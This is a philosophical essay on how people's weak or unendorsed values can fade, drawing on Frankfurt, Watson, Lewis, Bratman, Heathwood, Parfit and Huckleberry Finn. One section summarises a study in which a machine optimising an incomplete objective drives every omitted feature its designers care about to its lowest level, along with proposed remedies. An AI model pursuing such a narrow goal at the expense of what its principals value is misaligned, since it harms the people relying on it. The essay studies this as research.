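Fences are harder to use against ordinary drift. Gandhi knows how many pills he has taken, but Ana gets no signal when she loses 5 per cent of her concern for strangers, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that she may not notice. She could base her limit on something she can count, such as never giving away less than a tenth of her salary, but that would risk value capture.

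Not every small change leads to another. Alexander argues that a slope is slippery when a step along it makes people less willing or able to resist the next one. Losing her taste for window seats doesn't make Ana any readier to stop caring about her sister. Separate small losses can still add up. If Ana had fifty values with a weight of 0.02 each, they would make up everything she cared about, and she couldn't dismiss them one at a time by saying that each was only a fiftieth of the total.

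One participant in an online discussion compared small changes in values to ageing. Most people would much rather age another ten years and then stay that age forever than grow old and die normally. Similarly, the participant might not put much effort into preventing a small drift in apparently unimportant values, leaving slippery slopes aside. People do seem to think this way in practice, since they travel, read books and make new friends without worrying about what they will value afterwards. But the ten years of ageing are easy to accept because the ageing then stops. Someone who accepts a small drift in values usually has no guarantee that it will stop, and needs some other reason to think it will stay small.

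### Values that nobody is protecting

A weak value may also be lost because all the others are pursued too effectively. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a future shaped by goals that omitted just one part of human value could be worth almost nothing. Its best-known example is boredom. Minds that had all our other values but never tired of anything might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Their lives would be like Ana's repetitive life, except that they would have the power to remove all variety.

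*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of a machine's goal does serious damage. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can get more of one feature only by accepting less of another. Leaving resources for the omitted features does nothing to advance its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level.

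One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

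How far the total can fall depends on how low the neglected features can go. If none of the four features could drop below zero, the system would end up with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 units of each feature. The loss would be serious, but the designers would still keep about 70 per cent of the best total.

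Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any given amount if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible to achieve or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the features contribute separately to both value and resource use, each extra unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature increases.

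Even when values add, a small weight keeps a loss small only if things can't go very badly in that respect. The argument that Ana could lose at most 0.1 assumed that variety couldn't fall below zero. Suppose her third value were instead freedom from pain, also with a weight of 0.02, and the worst possible pain counted as −5,000. She could then lose 100 by neglecting it, which is far more than friendship and comfort are worth to her. If pain could get worse without limit, her possible loss would also be unlimited.

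Most people's lives don't meet these conditions very well. Ana isn't powerful enough to remove all the variety from her life for the sake of slightly better friendships, and she would get some variety anyway from the weather, her colleagues and her sister. A weak value is in more danger if a person has great power over her circumstances, or if an institution relentlessly pursues a few goals on her behalf.

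Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The machine could keep the omitted features as they are while it improves the others. Or the person could regularly review the machine's goal and change it to whatever she cares about most at that point, allowing for the resources each feature requires. Under suitable assumptions, a version that combines the two methods eventually reaches the best possible state. Reviewing the goal works because the person still cares about everything it leaves out. If Ana has stopped caring about variety, she can review her life every year and find nothing to correct. Keeping things as they are might still protect her, for instance if she had a standing arrangement to travel with friends each summer and never got round to cancelling it.

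### How good a future needs every value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider similar questions about the whole future of humanity. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future we could feasibly reach. They measure value by gambles, so the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain.

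Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a rich, free and peaceful future could fall far short of being mostly great because of a single flaw that hardly anyone living in it would notice. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, live more or less as they please, and have ended war and environmental destruction. These people might still create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as property. Or they might all live almost the same excellent life, which would be a great loss if diversity matters in itself.

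They suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, the product is about 0.35 if they all score 0.9. If nine score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is still 0.9 but the product is 0. On this view, a future can score high on average and still lack most of the possible value.

This doesn't mean we should expect to miss it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. A contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be bleak, and might be like our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Similarly, a person's life may be good even if it is far less good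 than it could have been.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples are mostly about what is really valuable, which may be quite different from what people give weight to. Suppose a man has always felt slightly uneasy about factory farming, but never enough to change what he eats. If the unease fades, he will eat as he did before, and by his own weights he will have lost almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. If they are right, his unease was his only response to something enormously important, and without it he is less likely to listen to anyone who tries to persuade him to take the animals' suffering more seriously.

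## What it is to endorse a preference

The man whose unease about factory farming fades might be glad to be rid of it, because he always thought he was being squeamish. Or he might have thought it was one of the better things about him and wished it were stronger. We can't tell which from the weakness of his unease, so we need to know whether he endorsed it on reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether endorsing a preference requires a further desire, a judgement or a policy, and about whether a preference can be a person's own if they don't endorse it.

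### Frankfurt's three addicts

Most of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to take a drug, from second-order desires, such as Ana's wish not to crave admiration. He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. If she wants a desire to be her will, she has a "second-order volition".

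On Frankfurt's account, a person identifies with a desire by forming a second-order volition in its favour, which means wanting that desire to be what moves him. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has such a volition, and he must already want to concentrate, at least a little. Not every second-order desire is a volition, because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want to take it and might even arrange beforehand that he can't get any.

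Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, struggles against it and always loses. Frankfurt thinks this man can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The third is a "wanton", someone with no second-order volitions. He may be clever about getting the drug, and may also want to give it up, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults sometimes act wantonly too.

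Frankfurt says that if the craving began to fade, the willing addict would take steps to strengthen it again. The unwilling addict would presumably be relieved, and the wanton wouldn't mind either way.

On this account, Ana disowns her craving for admiration because she doesn't want it to move her to act. She is like the unwilling addict, except that she can resist her craving. She has never asked herself whether she wants her liking for window seats to move her, so she is a wanton with respect to that preference.

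### Watson's objection and his alternative

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a higher-order desire should have any special authority. Ana craves admiration and wishes she didn't. If the wish is just another desire, it adds to the conflict without showing which side Ana is on. She might have picked it up from a puritanical aunt and not care whether it wins. We could require that she also want to have the wish, but then we can ask the same question about that third-order desire, and so on without end.

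Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise. Watson finds the reply arbitrary, since it seems only to forbid further questions. And if decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire don't matter, because a person can commit herself directly to finishing her work without first forming an attitude to her desire to finish it.

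Watson's own view comes from Plato. Some of our wants arise from judging that something is good, while others, such as hunger and anger, arise and persist whatever we think of their objects. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On this view, she endorses a desire if she judges that its object is worth pursuing. Second-order volitions follow from such judgements. If Ana thinks it better to visit her sister than to go to a party where colleagues will praise her, her reasons for thinking so are also her reasons for wanting her desire to visit to prevail.

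A person can want something without valuing it at all. In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he sees no value in the injury, not even a value outweighed by other things. More often, people do value what they want, but want it more than they think it is worth.

Two of Watson's other characters give up sex. One thinks sex is a good thing but expects a celibate life to be more fulfilling. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and give him no reason to act on them. By their own standards, only the first man loses something by giving up sex, even if he gains much more. The second man's frustration may still give him a reason of a kind, but only to get rid of the desire, which cold showers could do as well as sex.

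However, Watson thinks reason and appetite can agree. We value the pleasure of eating only because we get hungry, yet most of us would be sorry if someone removed our hunger and fed us tasteless capsules. We judge that it is good to have the appetite as well as to satisfy it. Ana can endorse her taste for football in the same way, even though she wants to play only while she has that taste.

Whether Ana endorses her craving for admiration therefore depends on what she thinks of admiration. If she thinks it is worthless, Watson agrees with Frankfurt that she disowns the craving. But she may think admiration is well worth having, and wish she didn't crave it only because the craving makes her anxious. In that case she does value admiration, but she wants it more than she values it.

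### Wholeheartedness

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notices that Frankfurt's later articles pay more attention to how a person relates to her higher-order desires, especially whether she identifies with them wholeheartedly. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe the resulting condition as requiring that a person be satisfied with a higher-order desire for it to count, meaning that she has no still higher desire against it. This is a better answer to the regress than the first one, because having no objection is not a further desire and so doesn't need another desire to support it.

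The condition also allows for mixed feelings. Suppose Ana wishes to be free of her craving for praise, but she suspects that it got her through university, and part of her resents the wish. She is not satisfied with the wish, so she neither endorses the craving nor wholly disowns it.

But Ana might have no objection to a higher-order desire only because she is too tired to object or has never thought to. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many philosophers find satisfaction insufficient because an unopposed desire may still be arbitrary or unrelated to what the person values.

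Someone else may also have arranged for her not to object. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like the lives it gives them. They may well have the desires they want to have and act on them without inner conflict. Watson admits that this is as much a problem for his own account as for Frankfurt's, since the state could condition its citizens' judgements too. So on any of these accounts, a person may endorse a preference without having come to endorse it in a way we should respect.

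### Valuing as desiring to desire

Watson holds that to think something good is also to desire it, but people seem to judge some things good without desiring them. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, ties valuing more closely to motivation by treating it as a kind of desire. Lewis concludes that to value something is to desire to desire it. A first-order desire isn't enough, because an addict may want to get high and hate himself for wanting it. The addict doesn't value getting high, but if he wishes he wanted to be sober, he values being sober.

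Ana doesn't value admiration on this view, because she wants not to want it. Lewis's and Frankfurt's accounts differ on desires a person has lost. In Frankfurt's terms, Ana can't have a second-order volition in favour of a desire she lacks. But if she lost her concern for strangers and wished she had it back, she would still value their welfare in Lewis's sense. The same is true of the person in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about becoming used to inequality. Lewis's account explains such worries well, but it seems too generous to say that someone still values strangers' welfare when she no longer feels or does anything for them.

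Frankfurt's doctor is also a difficulty, because he desires to desire the drug, yet it would be odd to say he values it. We could exclude him by counting only cases in which a person wants the desire for its own sake, not because it would be useful. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, raise a different doubt about treating valuing as a form of desire. Someone can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting those skills for herself. Lewis could reply that she wants her colleague to have them, and is glad to want this.

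Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, so a person can value something that isn't really a value. If Ana picked up a second-order desire from her aunt, she can ask whether she would still have it if she were better placed to judge. She can then criticise the desire without appealing to a third-order one.

### Policies about what to count as a reason

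Michael Bratman explains endorsement in terms of planning. As Sayre-McCord and Smith explain his view, a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing a reason. Ana might have a policy of ignoring praise when she decides which projects to take on. Bratman thinks such policies have authority because they help organise a person's life over time. Ana's policy can shape her choices for years, whereas a wish to be less vain might last only an evening.

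A policy can also decide between two desires when a person's judgement does not. Pettigrew's Blandine could think that music and physics are equally worth a life's work and still decide to give weight only to physics when she plans her future. She would then endorse her desire to pursue physics, but not her desire to pursue music, without judging that physics was better.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone can have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason at all. Suppose Ana followed a careers adviser's suggestion and made it her policy to count praise as a reason, though she still thought praise was worthless. It is hard to see how merely acting as if praise mattered would make the craving more her own. But if she can't have the policy without believing that praise matters, Bratman's account seems to rely on the kind of judgement Watson described.

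This objection is strong against a policy favouring something Ana thinks worthless. It is weaker in Blandine's case, because she believes both pursuits give her reasons and uses the policy only to decide how much weight to give each. Bratman's account is therefore most useful when a person's judgements allow more than one way of living.

### What is a person's own without reflection

A four-year-old may love her baby brother, be frightened when he is ill and keep checking that he is still breathing. She probably has no opinion about whether her love is worth having, so in Frankfurt's terms she is a wanton. But it would be strange to say the love isn't really hers.

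Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring fits this case well. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) explains that, on Jaworska's account, a person cares about something when she is emotionally vulnerable and attentive to it in a fairly intense, lasting and coherent way that makes it seem important to her. She need not judge that it is good, or feel pride or shame about her attitude to it. Jaworska thinks the capacity to care makes a lasting, cohesive self possible, and she applies the account to people with dementia.

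Sayre-McCord and Smith offer another way to separate what is a person's own from what she approves of. They point out that an alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink didn't move her, yet she couldn't honestly deny that the desire is a central part of who she is. They suggest that an attitude's stability under experience, new information and reflection makes it someone's own. They begin with the beliefs of a mother who is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but nothing would change her mind about her son. Her belief in him is characteristic of her, even though it rests on wishful thinking.

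Ana's craving could easily meet both conditions. Suppose she has had it since school, notices who gets praised, is elated by a compliment and broods when she gets none. She has told herself for years that none of this matters, but it has made no difference. The craving is then her own in Jaworska's sense and in Sayre-McCord and Smith's, but she doesn't endorse it. Sayre-McCord and Smith allow that Frankfurt may have given a good account of what people "willingly" own, and willing ownership is closer to what endorsement means.

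We can easily confuse the two questions when we talk about someone's "true self". Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Frankfurt's view seems to fit this case, but not that of a man who grew up in a violent gang, feels pity for its victims and wishes he didn't. Few of us would say that his pity is no part of his true self, though his second-order desire opposes it just as Sandra's opposes her craving. We seem to be judging by what we think of heroin and pity, not by what Sandra and the gang member think of them. So an intuition about someone's true self is poor evidence of what they endorse.

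### Judging something valuable and valuing it

Scheffler points out that a person can judge folk dancing to be valuable without valuing it. Ana may think that it takes skill, brings people together and deserves a public grant, but have no wish to dance or to watch others dance. She lacks the emotions that Scheffler thinks valuing requires, and folk dancing plays no part in her plans.

Watson partly allows for this, because he says we would doubt a person's claim to value something if it never moved her to act. But the example shows that judging something worthwhile isn't enough for valuing it. The judgement may not be necessary either, since Rafael never thought football worthwhile, yet it would be odd to class his interest in it with the squash player's urge.

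Parfit stopped wanting to be a poet without coming to think that poetry was less worthwhile. If valuing poetry were only judging it worthwhile, he would still have valued it as much as before. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves more than judging it worthwhile, so Parfit could have lost a value while his opinion of poetry stayed the same.

In his essay "Against Parsimony", the economist Albert Hirschman offers a simpler way to tell a value from a taste. We don't usually argue about tastes, and Hirschman thinks that once someone argues about one, even with herself, it has become a value. Neither Ana nor anyone else argues about her liking for window seats. But if she began to wonder whether she should keep eating meat, her liking for it would no longer be just a taste.

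Taken literally, Hirschman's test wrongly counts admiration as one of Ana's values, because she constantly argues with herself about her craving for it, even though she argues against it. It makes more sense to say that arguing about admiration makes it a question of value, and that what she values depends on which side she takes. People also have values they have never argued about. Ana, for example, has probably never asked herself whether she should care about her sister.

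We can observe the arguments people give for their choices. Liscio and colleagues used a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options for a Dutch municipality's energy policy, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. When a person's choice and explanation pointed to different values, some of the methods they tested gave priority to the explanation, on Scheffler's principle that people's values shape their deliberation. Taking account of these conflicts brought the estimates of people's values closer to those of human evaluators. But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can fluently defend a choice they never made, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the person had the value all along.

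### Where the verdicts differ

If Ana craves admiration but thinks it worthless, wishes she didn't crave it and refuses to count it as a reason, then Frankfurt, Watson, Lewis and Bratman all imply that she doesn't endorse her craving. They disagree when her judgements conflict with her second-order desires.

| Account | She thinks admiration worth having but wants to stop craving it | She thinks admiration worthless but wants the craving to move her |
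|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: a second-order volition | Disowned | Endorsed |
| Watson: a judgement of worth | Endorsed, but stronger than it should be | Not endorsed |
| Lewis: a desire to desire | Not valued | Valued |
| Bratman: a policy | Endorsed if she plans to count praise as a reason | Endorsed if she plans to count praise as a reason |
| Jaworska: caring | Her own, if the pattern of feeling is there | Her own, if the pattern of feeling is there |

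Frankfurt explicitly allows for the second case, though it may look far-fetched. He says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. If Ana couldn't say anything in favour of being vain and just found herself wanting to be, it would be hard to claim that she stood behind her vanity on reflection. Watson's account is better here, and it also seems better in the first case, where Ana objects to the anxiety and not to admiration.

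### Endorsement, strength and ends

None of these accounts makes endorsement depend on how strong a preference is. The unwilling addict disowns his craving even though it is stronger than any of his other desires. The man who is faintly uneasy about factory farming endorses that unease, because he thinks it is one of the better things about him, even though it is too weak to change what he eats. He could endorse it just as much if it became weaker.

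Endorsement doesn't depend on whether something is an end, either. The squash player may want to hit his opponent for its own sake, not to win the match or frighten anyone. Hitting him is then an end, but the player would be appalled if somebody thought it was one of his values.

People can also endorse a preference only as a means. A surgeon might cultivate a preference for keeping her distance from patients because it steadies her hand. She wants this preference to guide her at work, and she thinks she is right to have it. But she doesn't think distance is good in itself, and she would be happy to find after retiring that the preference was gone.

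## Preferences a person has but does not endorse

If Ana stopped craving admiration, she would probably be delighted, because she has wished for years that compliments mattered less to her. Her case suggests that losing a preference one doesn't endorse is never a loss. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A change in what a person wants is a loss only if it takes away something she stands behind.
2. Ana doesn't stand behind her craving for admiration.
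3. So if the craving goes, nothing that matters goes with it.

This argument from non-endorsement is attractive because it lets us respect Ana's own view of her life. Telling her she had lost something precious would seem to overrule her. The argument also explains why curing the unwilling addict looks like a benefit with no loss.

Pain raises a doubt about the idea, which Parfit considers, that a desire doesn't count towards someone's well-being if she would prefer not to have it. A person in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't hurt if she didn't mind it. The idea therefore implies that great pain can't be bad for her, which is absurd.

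But preferring not to have a desire is different from disowning it. The person in pain thinks she is right to want the pain to stop, and only wishes she had no reason to want it. If a drug stopped her minding the pain, she would normally be better off, so her example doesn't show that losing an unwelcome desire is a loss. To show that, we would need an example of someone who rejects his own desire.

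### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses the story to discuss conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. He uses "sympathy" for any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness, and distinguishes it from a judgement about what one ought to do.

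Huck's only principles are those of rural Missouri, where people treat slaves like any other property. As the raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience torments him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Then Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck is horrified, decides to report him, and immediately feels better.

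Huck sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says that Jim is white. Huck thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Bennett points out that every reason Huck can give is a reason to turn Jim in. Huck never decides that friendship matters more than property. He just finds that he can't turn Jim in. By Watson's standard, a person endorses a desire only if he judges its object worth pursuing, so Huck doesn't endorse his sympathy, and he sees giving in to it as a failure.

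If Huck's sympathy had faded the night before, he would have handed Jim over with a clear conscience. Jim would have lost his freedom, and Huck would have lost his only response to what slavery was doing to his friend. Yet according to the argument from non-endorsement, Huck would have lost nothing that mattered.

Even if the argument concerns only losses to the person who changes, and so excludes Jim's loss, Huck himself would be worse for the change. He would no longer sense something he used to feel, even if he couldn't explain the feeling, and that would make him worse whether or not he was less happy. By his own principles he would have improved, so we can call the change a loss only by judging it from another standpoint, as most people readily would here.

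Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. According to Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 1999 that Huck is praiseworthy because he does the right thing for the right reason, which is that Jim is a human being like him. Others think that someone who believes he is acting wrongly can at most be blameless. We don't have to settle this, because a feeling can be worth keeping even if acting on it earns no praise.

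Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals they should be proud of having seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side while remaining "decent fellows". On Bennett's reading, Himmler wanted his men to keep their sympathies but act against them, as he did himself. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to this conflict.

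Himmler approved of having sympathy, though not of being guided by it, whereas Huck saw his own sympathy as a weakness. Yet Huck's sympathy saved a man from slavery, and Himmler's saved none of his victims. So what a feeling leads someone to do may be a better guide than his opinion of it to how much is lost when it fades.

The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards had no such conflict. He taught that people in heaven will watch the torments of the damned without pity, because they will know it isn't fitting to pity those whom God doesn't pity. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life. If losing an unendorsed preference never matters, then someone with Edwards's principles would have no reason to regret losing whatever pity he still felt. But if his principles were wrong, his pity might have been the only thing that could make him doubt them.

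Sympathy can mislead people too. Bennett describes a sick child who screams and clings to his mother when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her sympathy, she would keep the doctor away. She should overrule it, but she has no reason to disown it. If it faded, she would find the visit easier, but she would be a worse mother in most other ways.

### A man taught to disown his desires

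Huck's sympathy matters mostly because it helps Jim. A person may also disown something whose loss would mainly affect himself. Rudy-Hiller discusses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's example of a man who grew up under puritanical rules and judges that bodily pleasures are forbidden. Suppose this man is attracted to other men and prays for years to be free of the attraction, which eventually fades.

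He is relieved, and he has some reason to be, because he no longer spends his days fighting the desire. But if he had given up the church's teaching instead, he might have fallen in love and shared his life with someone. He seems to have lost something that matters, even though his church persuaded him to despise it.

One reply is that he never really disowned the desire. For Sripada, to care about something is to want it for its own sake, to be committed to continuing to want it, to tend to judge it favourably, and to feel a range of emotions depending on how it fares. Sripada stipulates that the man does not care about sexual propriety in this sense, and only thinks he does because of how he was brought up.

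Rudy-Hiller adds the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to him and that he has been going through the motions. If the puritanical man is only in the grip of his church's rules, it isn't clear that he himself rejects his desires. The argument from non-endorsement then fails to apply to him, because it relies on the doubtful claim that he doesn't stand behind what he lost.

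However, this reply doesn't cover everyone taught to think this way. Some people care deeply about chastity. They are moved by stories of it, ashamed when they fall short, and determined not to give up the ideal. By Sripada's test, their disapproval of their desires is as much their own as the desires are. If we still think they lose something when their desires fade, we can't explain the loss by saying their disapproval came from outside.

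People who see the man's true self in his attraction rather than his disapproval may be relying on their own moral values. *Value Judgments and the True Self*, a 2014 paper by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, reports three studies of such judgements. In one, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. In another, these judgements depended on the observers' own moral values.

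The remaining study compared beliefs with feelings. In one of its stories, a man believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Liberal readers were more likely than conservative ones to treat the attraction as part of his true self. People tended to find the true self in whatever they approved of, whether it was a belief or a feeling, so they were not simply assuming that feelings are deeper than beliefs.

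These results help to explain our reactions to Sandra and the gang member. If a liberal reader feels certain that the puritanical man has lost part of who he really is, her certainty is evidence about her own values. She may still be right that he has lost something, but the reason would be that love and companionship are good for him, whether or not they were part of his true self.

Rudy-Hiller similarly advises philosophers who discuss moral responsibility to stop talking about real selves. He imagines a Huck who overcomes his sympathy and turns Jim in. This Huck acts on principles he learned from his neighbours and against what he cares about most, so the act doesn't express his real self, but we would still blame him for it.

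### Parfit's addictive drug

Some disowned desires seem to be worth nothing. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you go without for an hour. He gives you a lifetime supply, so you never feel that pain, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

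Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if they had it. Yet some theories imply that Parfit would make you better off by addicting you. Suppose we measure well-being by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones, weighted by strength. If each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 1 each day, you gain 9 a day, or 3,285 a year. If the desire then disappeared, you would lose that amount every year. The argument from non-endorsement seems much closer to the truth, since it implies that a cure would not make you worse off.

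Parfit can't solve the problem by ignoring every desire you would prefer not to have, because of what this would imply about pain. He instead proposes counting only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and the daily desires don't count separately because you took them into account when you formed that preference.

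Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds this definition unclear. A single injection is also a part of your life that you could easily consider as a whole, so the desire for it might be global too.

He also doubts that Parfit's story is possible. In the story, you want the injection very much, know that you are getting it and still want it while you get it, yet feel no pleasure. But Parfit himself thinks an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while she is having it. If so, the injections would be pleasant.

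The word "addiction" may also bias us. Heathwood quotes a psychology textbook according to which addiction involves significant distress or harm, but Parfit's drug causes neither. Heathwood compares the case to one in which a friend introduces you to a harmless food that you come to love and can have every day. People who look forward to their morning coffee don't usually think they would be better off without the desire for it.

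Some coffee drinkers wish they weren't addicted. Heathwood doesn't see why that wish should outweigh the stronger desires for coffee that they satisfy every day. He imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her averse to innocent pleasures that she regularly has. He thinks it would be best for her to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the milder frustration of going against it.

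This comparison creates a difficulty for Parfit. If only global preferences count, and this woman would prefer a life without the pleasures, they do her no good, and she loses nothing when she stops enjoying them. We wanted to say this about the drug, but it seems wrong about her. If we ignore desires because a person rejects them, we will also ignore good desires that she has been taught to reject.

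### Wanting something and being drawn to it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, suggests another way to separate the two cases. In one sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to act to get it. In a richer sense, she wants it if it genuinely attracts her. Heathwood thinks that getting what we want is good for us only when we want it in the richer sense.

He illustrates the first sense with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't look forward to doing this or enjoy the sound. It is hard to see how turning on radios does him any good, or what he would lose if the disposition vanished.

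Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict, as described, is probably like this man. Satisfying the addict's desire doesn't benefit him if he takes the drug without any enthusiasm, but it does if the drug appeals to him and he likes how it makes him feel, even though he wishes he weren't addicted.

Suppose that each of these people regularly gets what he or she wants, and that the desire then fades. The theories differ on whether this is a loss of well-being:

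| Desire that fades | Adding up all desires | Counting only global preferences | Counting only genuine attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug, which has no appeal | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| The drug, which has real appeal | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| Innocent pleasures that the person was taught to reject | Loss | No loss | Loss |

Counting genuine attraction gives the most plausible answers. The answer in the middle row is the most doubtful, because many people will feel that an addict's wish to be cured should be decisive. But if the addiction is to something as harmless and enjoyable as good coffee, his wish to be rid of it begins to look like the woman's aversion to innocent pleasures.

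A person can be attracted for a long time to something they do not endorse. Heathwood describes a smoker who gives up cigarettes and craves them almost constantly for a month. He most wants not to smoke, in the sense that he keeps choosing not to, but not smoking has no appeal for him. He would call it a dreadful month, and Heathwood agrees, because he went without everything that attracted him. When the craving goes, the smoker is grateful. He has lost a desire that made him miserable unless he satisfied it, which he could do only by damaging his health.

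### Defective desires

The smoker's craving is a defective desire, meaning one that seems bad for the person to satisfy. Many philosophers think such desires refute the view that people are better off when they get what they actually want. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) replies that satisfying a desire can be good in itself and still be bad on the whole because of its effects. If I am thirsty and drink from a river without knowing that it is polluted, I am much worse off afterwards, but we can still say that quenching my thirst was good while it lasted.

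Heathwood treats "inauthentic" desires in the same way. He thinks a desire can be at odds with someone's true self only in the sense that it conflicts with many of her other desires. Satisfying such a desire may make her worse off overall because doing so frustrates the others.

On this view, Ana's disapproval of her craving for praise counts but isn't decisive. Suppose she receives 50 compliments a year, each worth 2 to her. She also spends 150 days brooding because nobody has praised her, which subtracts 1 a day, and her wish to be less vain subtracts another 20. The craving's total value to her is 100 − 150 − 20 = −70, so she would be better off without it.

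Now suppose Ana becomes a popular actress. She receives 150 compliments a year and broods on only 50 days, so the craving is worth 300 − 50 − 20 = 230. If it faded and nothing replaced it, she would lose a lot of happiness. She might still be glad it had gone, perhaps because she thinks vanity is beneath her. But the argument from non-endorsement implies that she loses nothing in either case, which seems wrong in the actress's case.

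Heathwood's theory is only about well-being, which he separates from other ways of judging a life. He discusses a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who succeeds. Heathwood accepts that the terrorist is well off, and thinks this is part of why the case is so outrageous. The terrorist's life is dreadful by the standards of virtue. If he lost his hatred of children and found no other source of satisfaction, he might be worse off, but he would be a much better person.

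Some philosophers prefer to build value into the account of well-being. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes theories on which something benefits a person only if it is objectively valuable and she has a favourable attitude to it. On such theories, the terrorist would gain nothing from the suffering he causes. The puritanical man could lose something when his desires fade, as long as love is valuable and being drawn to it counts as a favourable attitude. If the attitude had to be endorsement, the theory would wrongly imply that he loses nothing, as the argument from non-endorsement does.

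### Preferences endorsed for want of anything better

People can also endorse preferences that they might be better off without. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. The philosopher Jon Elster based the idea on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have. The fox doesn't choose to change his mind, and he would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

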